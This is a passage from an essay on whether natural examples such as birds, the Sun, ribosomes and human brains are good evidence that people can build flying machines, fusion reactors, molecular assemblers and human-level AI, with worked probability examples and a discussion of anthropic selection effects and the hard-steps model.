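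A commenter on Epoch AI's explanation also raised the earlier objection that research doesn't consist of trials. This objection counts against the 8.9%, but it doesn't affect the factor of 1/(1 − *w*), which is the same whatever method produces the forecast for a possible technology.

A more serious problem is that "impossible" can mean either physically impossible or merely infeasible, and a natural instance refutes only the first. Suppose the initial 20% consisted of 5 points for the chance that physics forbids the machine and 15 points for the chance that people can't build it. After 64 failures, the forecast is 6.3% without a natural instance and 6.8% with one. It would be 8.9% if the natural instance removed both doubts, but justifying that larger increase takes an argument like Moravec's that engineers can achieve what evolution produced.

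Davidson's own treatment of AI fits the smaller increase. He put an initial weight of 10% on human-level AI being impossible, even though brains exist. He had raised that weight partly to cover the chance that the task has so many independent parts that a century of work would almost certainly fail to complete it, and the existence of brains doesn't rule that out. His first-trial probability also came mainly from a class of feasible technologies, and he put AI in that class because experts regard it as feasible in principle. Their opinion presumably rests partly on the existence of brains, so anyone who starts from his forecast and then raises it because brains exist is probably counting the same evidence twice.

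### Flight in 1850 without flying animals

We can test this by imagining the world of 1850 without birds, bats or flying insects, and asking what credence people there should have had in heavier-than-air flight.

They would still have had a good deal of evidence. People had flown kites for over two thousand years, which showed that moving air could support something heavier than itself. Balloons had carried passengers since 1783, which showed that people could survive and work in the air. The English engineer George Cayley had measured the lift on small surfaces, flown model gliders, and published the idea of using a fixed wing for lift and a separate device for thrust. Sycamore seeds would have spun slowly to the ground as they do here. Given this evidence, a 10% probability that some physical law rules out powered flight seems high.

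Suppose that, if physics permits the machine, it has a 25% chance of arriving within a century, which is Davidson's cautious figure for ambitious technologies. In a world with birds, the forecast for 1950 is then 25%. Without them it is 90% of 25%, or 22.5%, so the existence of birds raises the forecast by only 2.5 percentage points.

But that comparison treats the absence of flying animals as uninformative, when it would have been evidence that physics prohibits flight. Flight is very useful for escaping predators and finding food, and insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved it separately. If physics permits flight, a planet full of animals but no flyers would be surprising. If there were a 20% chance of this even with flight physically possible, the absence of flyers would raise the probability of a prohibition from 10% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 36%, and lower the forecast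 to 16%. So birds raise a reasonable credence from about 16% to 25%, a real but modest increase.

The result would have been different for people who had never seen a kite or anything else held up by moving air. They might have given a 95% probability to the view that anything heavier than air must fall. If there had also been no flying animals, their forecast would have been about 0.3%, and seeing one pigeon would have raised it nearly a hundredfold. By 1850, kites and gliders had already provided most of the evidence that a pigeon could. These inputs are all invented, and someone who thinks that animals would probably not have evolved flight even if it were possible should get a figure closer to 22.5%.

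The calculation holds effort fixed, so it may understate how much birds contributed to human flight. For centuries people jumped from towers with wings strapped to their arms because they had watched birds. Without flying animals, fewer people would have thought of trying, so human flight might well have come later even if people had been just as confident that it was physically possible.

People who saw birds fly still doubted that they could build a flying machine. Scientific American's 1869 article *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* considered flight by muscle power and called it "theoretically practicable, but practically impracticable". The writer knew of no available material as strong, stiff and light for its bulk as a goose quill, and concluded that people would not fly until somebody discovered one.

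## Comparing the natural instance with the planned machine: flight, fusion and molecular manufacturing

The Scientific American writer of 1869 who wanted a material as good as goose quill was considering a machine much like a bird, with light wings and muscle power. The machines that eventually flew had wooden frames, petrol engines and propellers. Birds were good evidence about some parts of those machines and almost no evidence about others. Before using a natural instance to judge whether people can build something, it therefore helps to compare it with the machine they actually plan to build. Five questions cover most of the differences:

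1. Does the natural system do the job that the machine has to do?
2. Would the machine use the same mechanism?
3. Would it be about the same size?
4. Would it operate in the same conditions, such as temperature, pressure and surroundings?
5. Could people assemble something like the natural system from parts, or did it have to grow or form by itself?

If the answer to one of these questions is no, the machine may still work, but evidence on that point has to come from an experiment or a calculation. Some frogs survive freezing, for example, but only at a few degrees below zero, while cryonics companies store bodies at about −196°C.

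Because organisms grow and machines are built, a machine may be harder or easier to make than its natural counterpart suggests. Growth produces things that are hard to manufacture, such as muscle that repairs itself. It also restricts the design, because an organism has to stay alive while it grows. An animal could hardly grow a freely spinning wheel, since its blood vessels and nerves would twist at the axle, but a mechanic can fit one in minutes.

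### Flight

The pioneers of aviation did learn from animals. Harvey, de Croon and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from natural flight for aviation*, describe the notebooks in which Cayley considered how animals power their movement, from caterpillars to herons and sea lions. Later in the nineteenth century, the German brothers Otto and Gustav Lilienthal studied storks. Otto built the first successful hang glider after many failed attempts to reproduce the stork's flight, and his book on bird flight contained the first written version of the equation that engineers still use for lift. In modern form it is:

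lift = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient

The lift coefficient depends mainly on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. Engineers can measure it on a small wing and use it, with some correction, to estimate the lift on a much larger one. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot and had about 47 square metres of wing. At an airspeed of 14 metres a second, it needed a coefficient of about 0.6, which an ordinary curved wing can provide. So the brothers could know that wings could carry 340 kilograms, even though no bird weighs that much.

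Wilbur Wright suggested that the brothers' method of keeping their flying machine level, by twisting its wings, came from watching buzzards twist their wing tips. The brothers disagreed about this, so it is unclear how much buzzards influenced their design.

Early aircraft designers also had to abandon much of the bird's design. In *The Airplane as a Bird*, a University of Houston radio essay, the engineer John Lienhard points out that early designers left vertical tails off their machines because birds don't have them. Birds manage without one by constantly making small, quick corrections, which no early pilot could match. Most early designs also had flapping wings, which were the most damaging feature to copy. Otto Lilienthal added flapping wings to his later designs and tried to fit one with a single-cylinder engine. He died in 1896 after losing control of a glider.

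A bird's wing provides lift, propulsion and control. Changing a flapping wing to get more thrust also changes its lift and steering, and after a crash it is hard to tell which of the three went wrong. Cayley's separation of lift from thrust, with control as a third function, let engineers work on each problem separately. The Wrights tested their wings and controls on gliders between 1900 and 1902, then added an engine and propellers. Later engineers could replace the propeller with a jet without starting over. Harvey and colleagues say that this separation set the direction of aircraft design for the next century, and that most progress in that century came from engineering theory and experiments rather than further study of animals.

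Flapping also gets harder as wings get bigger, because the mechanism must repeatedly stop and reverse a heavier wing against larger forces. People eventually achieved human-powered flapping flight with the Snowbird, whose 32-metre wingspan was wider than that of many small airliners. It flew level for about 20 seconds in 2010, more than a century after the Wrights' first flight. (Harvey and colleagues give 2006, apparently by mistake.) The largest aircraft have wider wingspans than any animal has ever had, but no aircraft is as small as the tiniest flying insects, whose wings span about a millimetre.

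Researchers still disagree about whether flapping saves energy in small machines. Some studies suggest that small flapping wings can use less power than fixed ones, especially if they recover energy from their own wake. Jim Usherwood of the Royal Veterinary College, who has studied pigeon flight, thinks people too readily assume that biology is efficient. In *Want to fly?* (2008), he recommends helicopters for efficient hovering, even at very small sizes.

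Engineers did not need to fully understand animal flight before they could fly. Biologists first captured a pigeon's wingbeats accurately in a 1948 paper. In 1973 and 1996, they described two of the main ways insects get enough lift, decades after airliners began crossing oceans.

Birds matched the aeroplane on two of the five questions: they used wings for lift and flew through ordinary air. They differed in propulsion, in size, and in being grown. Engineers had already tested something that addressed each difference. Ships had used propellers for decades, gliders had carried people, and wood and cloth were good enough substitutes for bone and feathers.

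### Fusion

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. It powers the Sun, but the Sun is a much worse guide to building a reactor than a bird is to building an aeroplane.

The centre of the Sun is at about 15 million °C and is 150 times as dense as water. Even there, fusion produces only about 277 watts per cubic metre according to models, less than a resting human body produces per unit volume. The Sun is bright because its core is enormous. At the same power density, a power station producing a gigawatt of heat would need 3.6 million cubic metres of fuel, a cube more than 150 metres on each side, held at the pressure of the Sun's centre.

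Fusion in the Sun is slow because it starts with ordinary hydrogen. Two protons have to meet, and one has to turn into a neutron during the encounter, which almost never happens. A typical proton in the core goes on the order of a billion years before it fuses. The Sun can still run on this reaction because its gravity holds the gas in place for that long. Engineers can't use gravity to confine the fuel, since even the smallest stars that burn hydrogen have about 80 times the mass of Jupiter.

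Reactor designers therefore changed the fuel, the conditions and the means of confinement. Most designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavier forms of hydrogen, which fuse far more readily because no proton has to become a neutron. They usually heat the fuel to above 100 million °C, several times the temperature of the Sun's centre. In a *tokamak*, a doughnut-shaped machine, magnetic fields keep a very low-density plasma away from the walls for seconds or minutes. In laser fusion, the fuel becomes far denser than lead and burns in about a tenth of a billionth of a second, before it can fly apart.

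These methods have to satisfy the Lawson criteria. The temperature must be high enough, and so must the density multiplied by the time for which the plasma keeps its energy. A record temperature is therefore not enough by itself. A plasma with half the density can do as well if it keeps its energy for twice as long, but Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, warn that neither density nor time can make up for too low a temperature.

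#### The ignition result

The first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than it received took place on 5 December 2022 at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Its 192 beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, which gives off X-rays. These blast away the outside of a peppercorn-sized, diamond-coated capsule, and the rest implodes and compresses the fuel. Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* (2022) reported that 2.05 megajoules (MJ) of laser light produced 3.15 MJ of fusion energy. The *target gain*, fusion energy divided by the laser energy that reaches the target, was about 1.5.

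Powering the laser took about 300 MJ from the grid, so the experiment returned about 1% of the energy the facility used. The shot was either a net gain or a large loss, depending on where the input is measured.

A simple formula gives the target gain that a power station would need just to run its own laser:

required gain = 1 / (laser efficiency × share of fusion energy turned into electricity)

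NIF's laser turned about 0.7% of its electricity into light on target. A plant that turned 40% of its fusion energy into electricity would need a gain of about 370 just to power that laser. With a laser that was 10% efficient, it would need a gain of 25, and considerably more to have electricity left to sell. Designers of a power station would certainly choose a more efficient laser than NIF's, which exists mainly for research on nuclear weapons.

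Forecasts for NIF were first too optimistic and then too pessimistic. The facility opened in 2009 and missed its original 2012 target for ignition. In 2016 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that oversees it, doubted that the laser would ever succeed. Both the people who set the deadline and the later doubters knew that fusion powers the Sun. They disagreed about whether this laser could compress a capsule evenly enough, and the Sun provides no evidence about that.

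#### Results in 2025 and 2026

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports a record yield of 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of laser light on 7 April 2025, a gain of 4.13. The last column of the table assumes that each shot used 300 MJ from the grid.

| NIF experiment | Laser energy on target | Fusion energy | Target gain | Share of grid energy returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 2.05 MJ | 3.15 MJ | 1.5 | 1.1% |
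| February 2024 | 2.2 MJ | 5.2 MJ | 2.4 | 1.7% |
| February 2025 | 2.05 MJ | 5.0 MJ | 2.4 | 1.7% |
| April 2025 | 2.08 MJ | 8.6 MJ | 4.1 | 2.9% |

*Affordable, manageable, practical, and scalable (AMPS) high-yield and high-gain inertial fusion* (2025), a paper on Pacific Fusion's planned machine, gives a similar figure of 1.6% for the February 2024 shot, counting the 330 MJ stored in the laser's capacitors as the input energy.

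The two 2025 experiments in the table used the same improved capsule design. Earlier capsules had a sharp-edged layer of tungsten inside the carbon shell, and simulations suggested that these edges made the shell mix with the fuel. In the new design, the amount of tungsten rises and falls gradually. The new capsules produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the closest comparable experiment with the old design, according to a Russian news report, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026). One shot with the new design released 5 MJ and the next released 8.6 MJ. The laboratory attributes the difference to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser light. A power station couldn't tolerate that much variation. It would also need to fire perhaps 5 to 20 times a second, according to OKDIARIO's *California fires the world’s largest energy laser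 at a target*, while NIF took almost three years to achieve its first ten ignitions.

Brunton (2026), the facility's director, reports in the presentation *National Ignition Facility Update* that debris had since damaged the laser's final optics and that staff had temporarily reduced its energy to 1.9 MJ while they refurbished it. In April, NNSA (2026) approved an upgrade that Brunton expects to raise the laser's energy to 2.6 MJ and allow fusion yields above 30 MJ from 2032. A yield of 30 MJ would still be only a tenth of the energy that NIF drew from the grid for a shot in 2022.

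No machine that confines plasma with magnets has yet reached a gain of 1. The best recent result came from JET, a tokamak in England, which released 69 MJ in a 2023 experiment with a gain of 0.37. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, is building SPARC, a tokamak it designed for a gain above 10. In July 2026, the company's chief executive said SPARC was about 80% complete but gave no new completion date, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. A month later, Shankland (2026) wrote in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, on the company's blog, that SPARC would start operating in the coming months.

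Shankland says the company doesn't need NIF as a precedent, and this seems right. SPARC uses magnets instead of lasers, so decades of experiments with other tokamaks are better evidence of the company's chances. He also lists tests of the company's new superconducting magnets, which reviewers had considered the main risk. A company raising money has a reason to sound confident, but people will be able to check this forecast fairly soon.

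Other 2026 results addressed parts of the problem. Portfolio's *Évtizedek óta ígérik* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that the American company Helion reached 150 million °C and produced measurable deuterium–tritium fusion, a first for a privately funded machine. It also describes a Canadian and British project that passed about 12 million °C by mechanical compression, without lasers or superconducting magnets. That is close to the temperature of the Sun's centre but only about a tenth of what a deuterium–tritium reactor needs. Xataka's *Europa vuelve a poner a prueba una de sus grandes apuestas* reports that Germany's Wendelstein 7-X began a new series of experiments that aims to hold plasma for more than 500 seconds.

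Portfolio says that the 2022 NIF result essentially proved that controlled fusion is physically feasible. People already knew from the Sun that the reaction was possible, and had set it off in hydrogen bombs since 1952. The NIF result added a proof of concept at laboratory scale. It is still unknown whether anyone can sell electricity from fusion.

### Molecular manufacturing

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way to build products by guiding molecules so that they react only at chosen places. The natural instance is inside every living cell. A *ribosome* builds a protein by joining amino acids in the order that a strand of RNA specifies. *Enzymes*, most of which are proteins, hold molecules in position so that particular chemical bonds form or break.

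Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, argued that chemists could learn to design new proteins, then use them as parts for machines that position reactive molecules with atomic precision. Those machines could build devices to complex atomic specifications, possibly from materials that cells never use. Drexler matched the parts of ordinary machines with parts found in cells, such as the rotary motor that turns some bacteria's tails and the stiff protein tubes that can serve as struts.

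An obvious objection in 1981 was that nobody could predict how a natural protein would fold. Drexler replied that design was an easier problem. A scientist predicting a natural protein's shape must work with whatever sequence evolution produced, but a designer can choose a sequence that folds reliably and ignore the rest. In a 1988 note, Drexler reported that design had made substantial progress compared with prediction. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins by computer, so the first step of the 1981 proposal has gone well.

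The dispute is mostly about the next step, the *assembler*. Drexler popularised this idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), describing a molecular device that could build almost anything the laws of nature allow. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey of machines that copy themselves, compares the assembler to both an industrial robot and a ribosome. These comparisons suggest quite different machines, since a robot is rigid and usually works in dry air, while a ribosome is flexible and works in water.

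#### Smalley's objections and Drexler's replies

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, made two objections to assemblers in 2001. He argued that a chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, so an assembler would need several "fingers" to control them. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into a space about a nanometre across. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off at the right time.

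Drexler replied that an assembler would bring two reactive molecules together at the right place and angle, and they would then react through ordinary chemistry. It would not need to hold each atom separately. Ribosomes and enzymes build precise structures without anything like the fingers Smalley described, so Smalley's objection could not apply to every molecular machine.

In a published exchange with Drexler in 2003, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry. But enzymes and ribosomes need water, and he argued that a machine that worked in water could not produce steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his proposed factories would contain no enzymes and would instead use rigid parts, conveyors and computer control to guide reactions mechanically.

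That answer avoids the problem with water but gives up much of the support from biology. The ribosome shows that some molecular machines can build things precisely, but not that a dry, rigid one can, so Smalley was entitled to ask for separate evidence.

There is a little experimental evidence for molecular manufacturing. In 1999 Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule and bond it to an iron atom on a silver surface. In at least this case, the tip was neither too fat to position the molecule nor too sticky to release it. But they worked with one molecule at a time, in a vacuum at a very low temperature, which is very different from how a factory would operate.

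#### Soft machines and the 2006 review

The physicist Richard Jones took cells more seriously as a guide to design, and in his 2004 book *Soft Machines* he doubted Drexler's rigid machines as a result. At the scale of molecules, constant collisions with water molecules shake everything, surfaces stick together strongly, and water is effectively as thick as syrup. A rigid gear would have to resist all of this, but proteins make use of it, because random shaking brings molecules together and helps flexible parts change shape. Jones therefore thought that biology supports a nanotechnology of soft, wet machines but does not prove that miniature factories made of diamond would work.

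Drexler's supporters can reply that the same reasoning would have supported flapping aircraft. Evolution had to work with soft materials that organisms could grow in water, and engineers have often done better without such limits. The comparison with flight is fair but limited, because the Wrights had gliders and working propellers, whereas designers of diamond factories have mainly had calculations.

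A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed molecular manufacturing in 2006. It accepted that researchers could calculate what such systems might do in theory, but said that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency that people would eventually attain. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. The committee declined to say whether the machines would work, though some readers took its review as a polite rejection.

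The prediction is so hard because small error rates compound over many steps. If each step goes wrong with probability *e*, the chance of completing *N* steps without an error is (1 − *e*)^*N*. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, which is about the best ribosomes manage, a protein of 300 amino acids comes out perfect 97% of the time, and the cell can break down the failures. For a part that took a million steps, the chance would be about 1 in 10⁴³. To have an even chance of making that part perfectly, a machine would need an error rate below about 1 in 1.4 million, or some way to find and correct its mistakes. This calculation doesn't rule out a molecular factory, but ribosomes are evidence only that short products can be made reliably.

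The five questions give different results for two versions of the proposal. Machines made from designed proteins share their mechanism, size and surroundings with natural ones, and people can already grow the parts in bacteria. Rigid, dry factories share little with natural machines beyond their size and the general idea of guiding reactions. Someone could reasonably be close to certain about the first version and give the second a low probability, even though people cite the ribosome in favour of both.

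### The three cases together

| Question | Flight | Fusion | Molecular manufacturing with rigid machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same job? | Partly: birds lift themselves but not a passenger | Partly: the Sun releases energy but supplies no electricity | Partly: ribosomes make proteins but not diamond or steel |
| Same mechanism? | For lift but not propulsion | Fusion, but with different fuel and no help from gravity | Guided reactions, but with rigid parts instead of flexible ones |
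| Same size? | No, much larger | No, vastly smaller | Roughly, for the individual machines |
| Same conditions? | Yes, ordinary air | No, much hotter | No, dry instead of wet |
| Grown or assembled? | Birds grow; people assemble aeroplanes | The Sun formed under gravity; people assemble reactors | Cells grow their machines; nobody has assembled the rigid kind |
| Outcome by 2026 | Powered flight in 1903, about a century after Cayley's first fixed-wing design | Target gain above 1 after about 70 years of research, but no power station | Designed proteins, but no general-purpose assembler 45 years after Drexler's paper |

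Nature had examples of all three technologies from the start, but flight is now routine, fusion has worked only in experiments, and molecular manufacturing may never work in its original form. A forecaster who knew only that nature had an example of each could not have predicted these different outcomes.

Counting the matches in the table would not have helped much either, since aeroplanes differ from birds in several ways. How well people understand the natural version also does not seem to matter most. Physicists had worked out the Sun's main reactions by the end of the 1930s, before serious fusion research began, and the Wrights flew decades before anyone could explain how bees fly.

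A better guide may be whether engineers already have a tested replacement for whatever they can't copy. Aviation had propellers and gliders. Fusion researchers had to replace gravity with magnets or lasers, and spent decades discovering how hot plasma escapes or fuel compresses unevenly. Nobody has yet demonstrated a replacement for the warm water in which natural molecular machines work.

Fusion has also received more effort. Governments and investors have spent many billions of dollars on it, while one of the main collaborations on diamond assembly had 23 researchers. The lack of an assembler is therefore weaker evidence against molecular manufacturing than the lack of a power station is against fusion.

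Three famous cases can't establish a rule, especially when the explanation comes after the outcomes. But the question about replacements doesn't depend on hindsight, because in 1900 people could already see propellers driving steamships and read about Lilienthal's glides.

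## Allowing for selection effects: what the evolution of intelligence shows

People who cite human intelligence as evidence of how hard intelligence is to produce are themselves examples of it. If intelligence had not evolved on Earth, nobody here would be asking the question. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because we could have observed only some of the possible outcomes. Someone watching a propeller drive a steamship in 1900 did not face this problem, because they would have been there to see the result even if the propeller had failed.

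### The evolutionary argument and its two versions

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosophical paper on machines that surpass people, put the argument from evolution in two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.

Chalmers concluded that, without defeaters, machines at least as intelligent as an average human will exist within centuries. Defeaters include disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. He reasoned that evolution produced human intelligence without using intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to produce it much faster.

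He also noted that the argument could fail if evolution needed some non-mechanical process, a history too complex to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. To address these doubts, he reworded both premises to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes the second premise easier to accept, but anyone who suspects that evolution was very lucky will now reject the first. The rewording clarifies the argument but gives no reason to think that luck played a small part.

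Shulman and Bostrom separated two arguments that Chalmers's second premise could stand for. They called one the *argument from problem difficulty*:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, it was not extremely hard for evolution to do.
3. If it was not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

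They regarded premise 1 as well established and were willing to grant premise 4. Premise 3 needs separate evidence about engineers. In the slide presentation *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman mentioned fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution but relatively easy for a modern civilisation. The advantage of planning over blind search probably varies from problem to problem, so premise 3 is a reasonable expectation but not a law.

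The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* keeps premises 1 and 2 but doesn't rely on engineers being clever. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that makes random changes to a set of designs, tests them, keeps the best and repeats. The argument replaces premises 3 and 4 with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to do, within a human timescale, as much of this searching as natural selection did.

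Both arguments need premise 2. Shulman and Bostrom's main contribution was to show that premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1, though it may seem to.

### How intelligence could have been a fluke

They described two possible worlds. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life eventually produce intelligence. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces it. (The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.) In both worlds, every civilisation that investigates its past will find that intelligence evolved on its planet. So the human brain proves that intelligence is physically possible, but it may be very weak evidence of how hard intelligence is to produce.

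Most capacities in nature don't have this problem. Shulman compared intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find prey. Humans could have evolved on a planet without sonar, so if sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on such a planet. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that sonar exists on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers. Finding it on Earth makes the 100% hypothesis 100 times as likely as the 1% hypothesis.

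Flight is an even better case, because none of the four groups that evolved it separately are our ancestors. Our ancestors may have depended on flying insects, for example to pollinate plants they ate, but they could have managed without birds or bats. Someone in 1850 could therefore reasonably infer from birds and bats that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce flight, but could not safely infer the same about human intelligence from the existence of humans.

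### Two rules for reasoning about our own existence

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this effect, and the two leading proposals give very different answers.

Under the *self-sampling assumption*, each of us should reason as if we were randomly selected from all the observers in a reference class. The reference class here is a set of observers, such as everyone who belongs to an evolved civilisation, not a set of past projects.

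Some people also accept the *self-indication assumption*, that your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers like you exist over hypotheses on which few do, other things being equal. Shulman illustrated the idea with a radio show that tosses a coin, then phones one random number from the directory if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. If you get a call, you should think tails much more likely than heads. People who accept the assumption treat existing as similar to getting the call. Critics reply that, unlike the people in the directory, nobody was there to be picked before they existed.

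Suppose, for example, that two hypotheses are equally likely before we consider our own existence. On the "common" hypothesis, intelligence arises on half of all planets with life, and on the "rare" hypothesis it arises on one in a million. Under both, there are ten billion planets with life, and every civilisation has the same number of people.

*Naive updating* treats Earth as a planet picked at random. The chance of finding intelligence on it is 0.5 under the common hypothesis and 0.000001 under the rare one, a likelihood ratio of 500,000. This raises credence in the common hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.999998.

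Under the *self-sampling assumption*, we compare observers instead of planets. There would be about five billion civilisations if the common hypothesis is true and about 10,000 if the rare one is, but in both cases all of their members would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the credence stays at 0.5.

Under the *self-indication assumption*, we weight each hypothesis by the number of observers it implies. Five billion civilisations is 500,000 times as many as 10,000, so the credence rises to 0.999998, as it does under naive updating.

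The self-sampling result holds only if there are so many planets that observers would almost certainly exist somewhere even if intelligence were rare. With fewer planets, the existence of any observers becomes evidence against the hypothesis that intelligence is rare. The number of planets doesn't affect the other two results.

| Planets with life | Chance of at least one civilisation if intelligence is rare | Credence in the common hypothesis under self-sampling |
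|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.999998 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.999 |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.61 |
| 10 billion | Almost 100% | 0.5 |

The observable universe has very roughly 10²³ stars, so if nothing existed beyond it, even a person who used the self-sampling assumption should reject the figure of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The figure is tenable only if the universe is infinite or vastly larger than the part we can see. Many cosmologists take that possibility seriously.

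The self-indication assumption would help the evolutionary argument if it were correct, but it has consequences that are hard to accept. Shulman and Bostrom considered someone whose other evidence made it a trillion trillion times as likely that intelligence has a 1-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of evolving as that it evolves easily. Under the assumption, that person should still happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve. Anyone who gives the slightest credence to a universe with infinitely many observers like us would also have to become certain that we live in one.

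The assumption doesn't favour the easiest evolution of intelligence either. If intelligence usually appeared early, fewer observers would find themselves on a planet as old as ours, and if intelligent species were common and travelled between stars, aliens might have settled Earth before we could evolve. The assumption therefore favours explanations in which civilisations like ours are common but destroy themselves or don't travel between stars. It can also make it much more probable that we live in a computer simulation, since simulated observers could outnumber all others.

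The self-sampling assumption has its own difficulty, since there is no agreed way to choose the reference class. Shulman and Bostrom left the choice between the two approaches open. In a reply to his critics, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers said he was fairly sympathetic to the self-indication assumption. But that assumption supports the evolutionary argument so strongly that almost no fact about evolution could make a difference, which seems a good reason not to rely on it alone. It is more informative to ask how much of the argument we can recover using only the self-sampling assumption and the biological record.

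### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Observers must find that intelligence evolved at least once on their planet, among their own ancestors. This selection effect doesn't guarantee that similar abilities evolved independently in other animals, so it can't explain the cases where they did.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom mention a crow named Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in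 a mirror.

These animals make it unlikely that complex learning or tool use was the step that needed extraordinary luck. Anyone who gave that possibility some weight should now be less confident that intelligence is hard to evolve.

Luck could still have mattered in three main ways. One is that the common ancestor's nervous system was unusually good to build on. Eyes, for example, evolved perhaps 40 times, but all of them use related light-sensitive proteins that the animals' common ancestor already had, so the number of times they evolved doesn't prove that eyes are easy to evolve. Similarly, octopuses and humans might both have benefited from one very lucky feature of their common ancestor, an ancient worm.

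Intelligent species may also have benefited from the same luck in their surroundings. If large brains could spread on land only after an asteroid killed most of the dinosaurs, then crows, elephants and humans all owe their intelligence partly to that accident. This would matter less for octopuses, which live in the sea, and engineers don't need such an accident to build intelligent machines.

The most important possibility for AI is that the hard part of evolving human-level intelligence lies between these animals and humans. Chess programs beat people at chess without being a step toward general intelligence, and a crow's brain may likewise not be a step toward a human one. We have no evidence that human-level intelligence evolved more than once. But this is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from doing so. Humans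 have become the dominant tool users and have driven many species to extinction, possibly including the Neanderthals.

The animal evidence is fairly good for the evolution from early nervous systems to crows and octopuses. It is weakest for the final step to human intelligence, which people who want to build human-level AI would most like to know about.

### The timing of evolution and the hard-steps model

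The dates of evolutionary events are another way to allow for the selection effect, because observers had to evolve, but not at any particular time.

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time humans took to evolve was within a factor of about two of the Sun's lifetime. He saw no reason for the typical time for intelligence to evolve to be close to the lifetime of a star. If it were much shorter, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it were much longer, intelligence would not evolve in time on most planets, and on the few where it did, it would often evolve late, as it did on ours. Carter therefore concluded that intelligence is rare.

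His *hard-steps model* makes this more precise. A hard step is an evolutionary change that is necessary for observers to evolve but would take longer, on average, than the planet can support life. If *n* such steps must happen in order, the chance that all of them happen within a time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*. Among planets that complete every step while still habitable, the share that finish within the first fraction *f* of the habitable period is therefore *fⁿ*.

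Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for roughly another 1.1 billion, so humans arrived about 80% of the way through. If evolving intelligence takes one hard step, 80% of the planets where it evolves would have reached it by this stage. With seven hard steps, the share falls to 0.8⁷, or 21%, and with a hundred, to about one in five billion. So if the model is right, the evolution of intelligence may have depended on a few extremely unlikely steps, but it can't have depended on hundreds.

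The timing limits how many hard steps there were, but not how hard each one was. The economist Robin Hanson explained why using the example of a burglar who has an hour to open five locks by trial and error. If we hear only about the burglars who succeed, the hardest locks all seem to have taken about the same time. Even a lock that would normally take a million years would open in 0.2 or 0.3 of an hour on average, because we never hear about the slower attempts. Seven steps with a chance of about 1 in 10¹⁴³ each would make intelligence as rare as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ without making their dates look any different.

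In the model, the hard steps on successful planets fall as if scattered at random over the period, so they rarely bunch together. If there were seven, and the last was the appearance of humans, the other six would be spread over about 4.5 billion years. There is less than a 1% chance that any of those six also came in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

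Shulman concluded, encouragingly for AI, that hard steps in the distant past probably involved problems computer engineers don't have to solve, such as making complex cells. However, the model allows one hard step in recent times, and that step could be the evolution of human intelligence. Carter's first list had only two hard steps, the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the development of the brain.

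### The 2025 dispute over hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that there may have been no hard steps. They compiled eight published lists of candidates, each of which includes the origins of life and humans. They examined five popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. These events are on average 0.84 billion years apart, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest. Mills and colleagues accept that this even spacing fits Carter's model.

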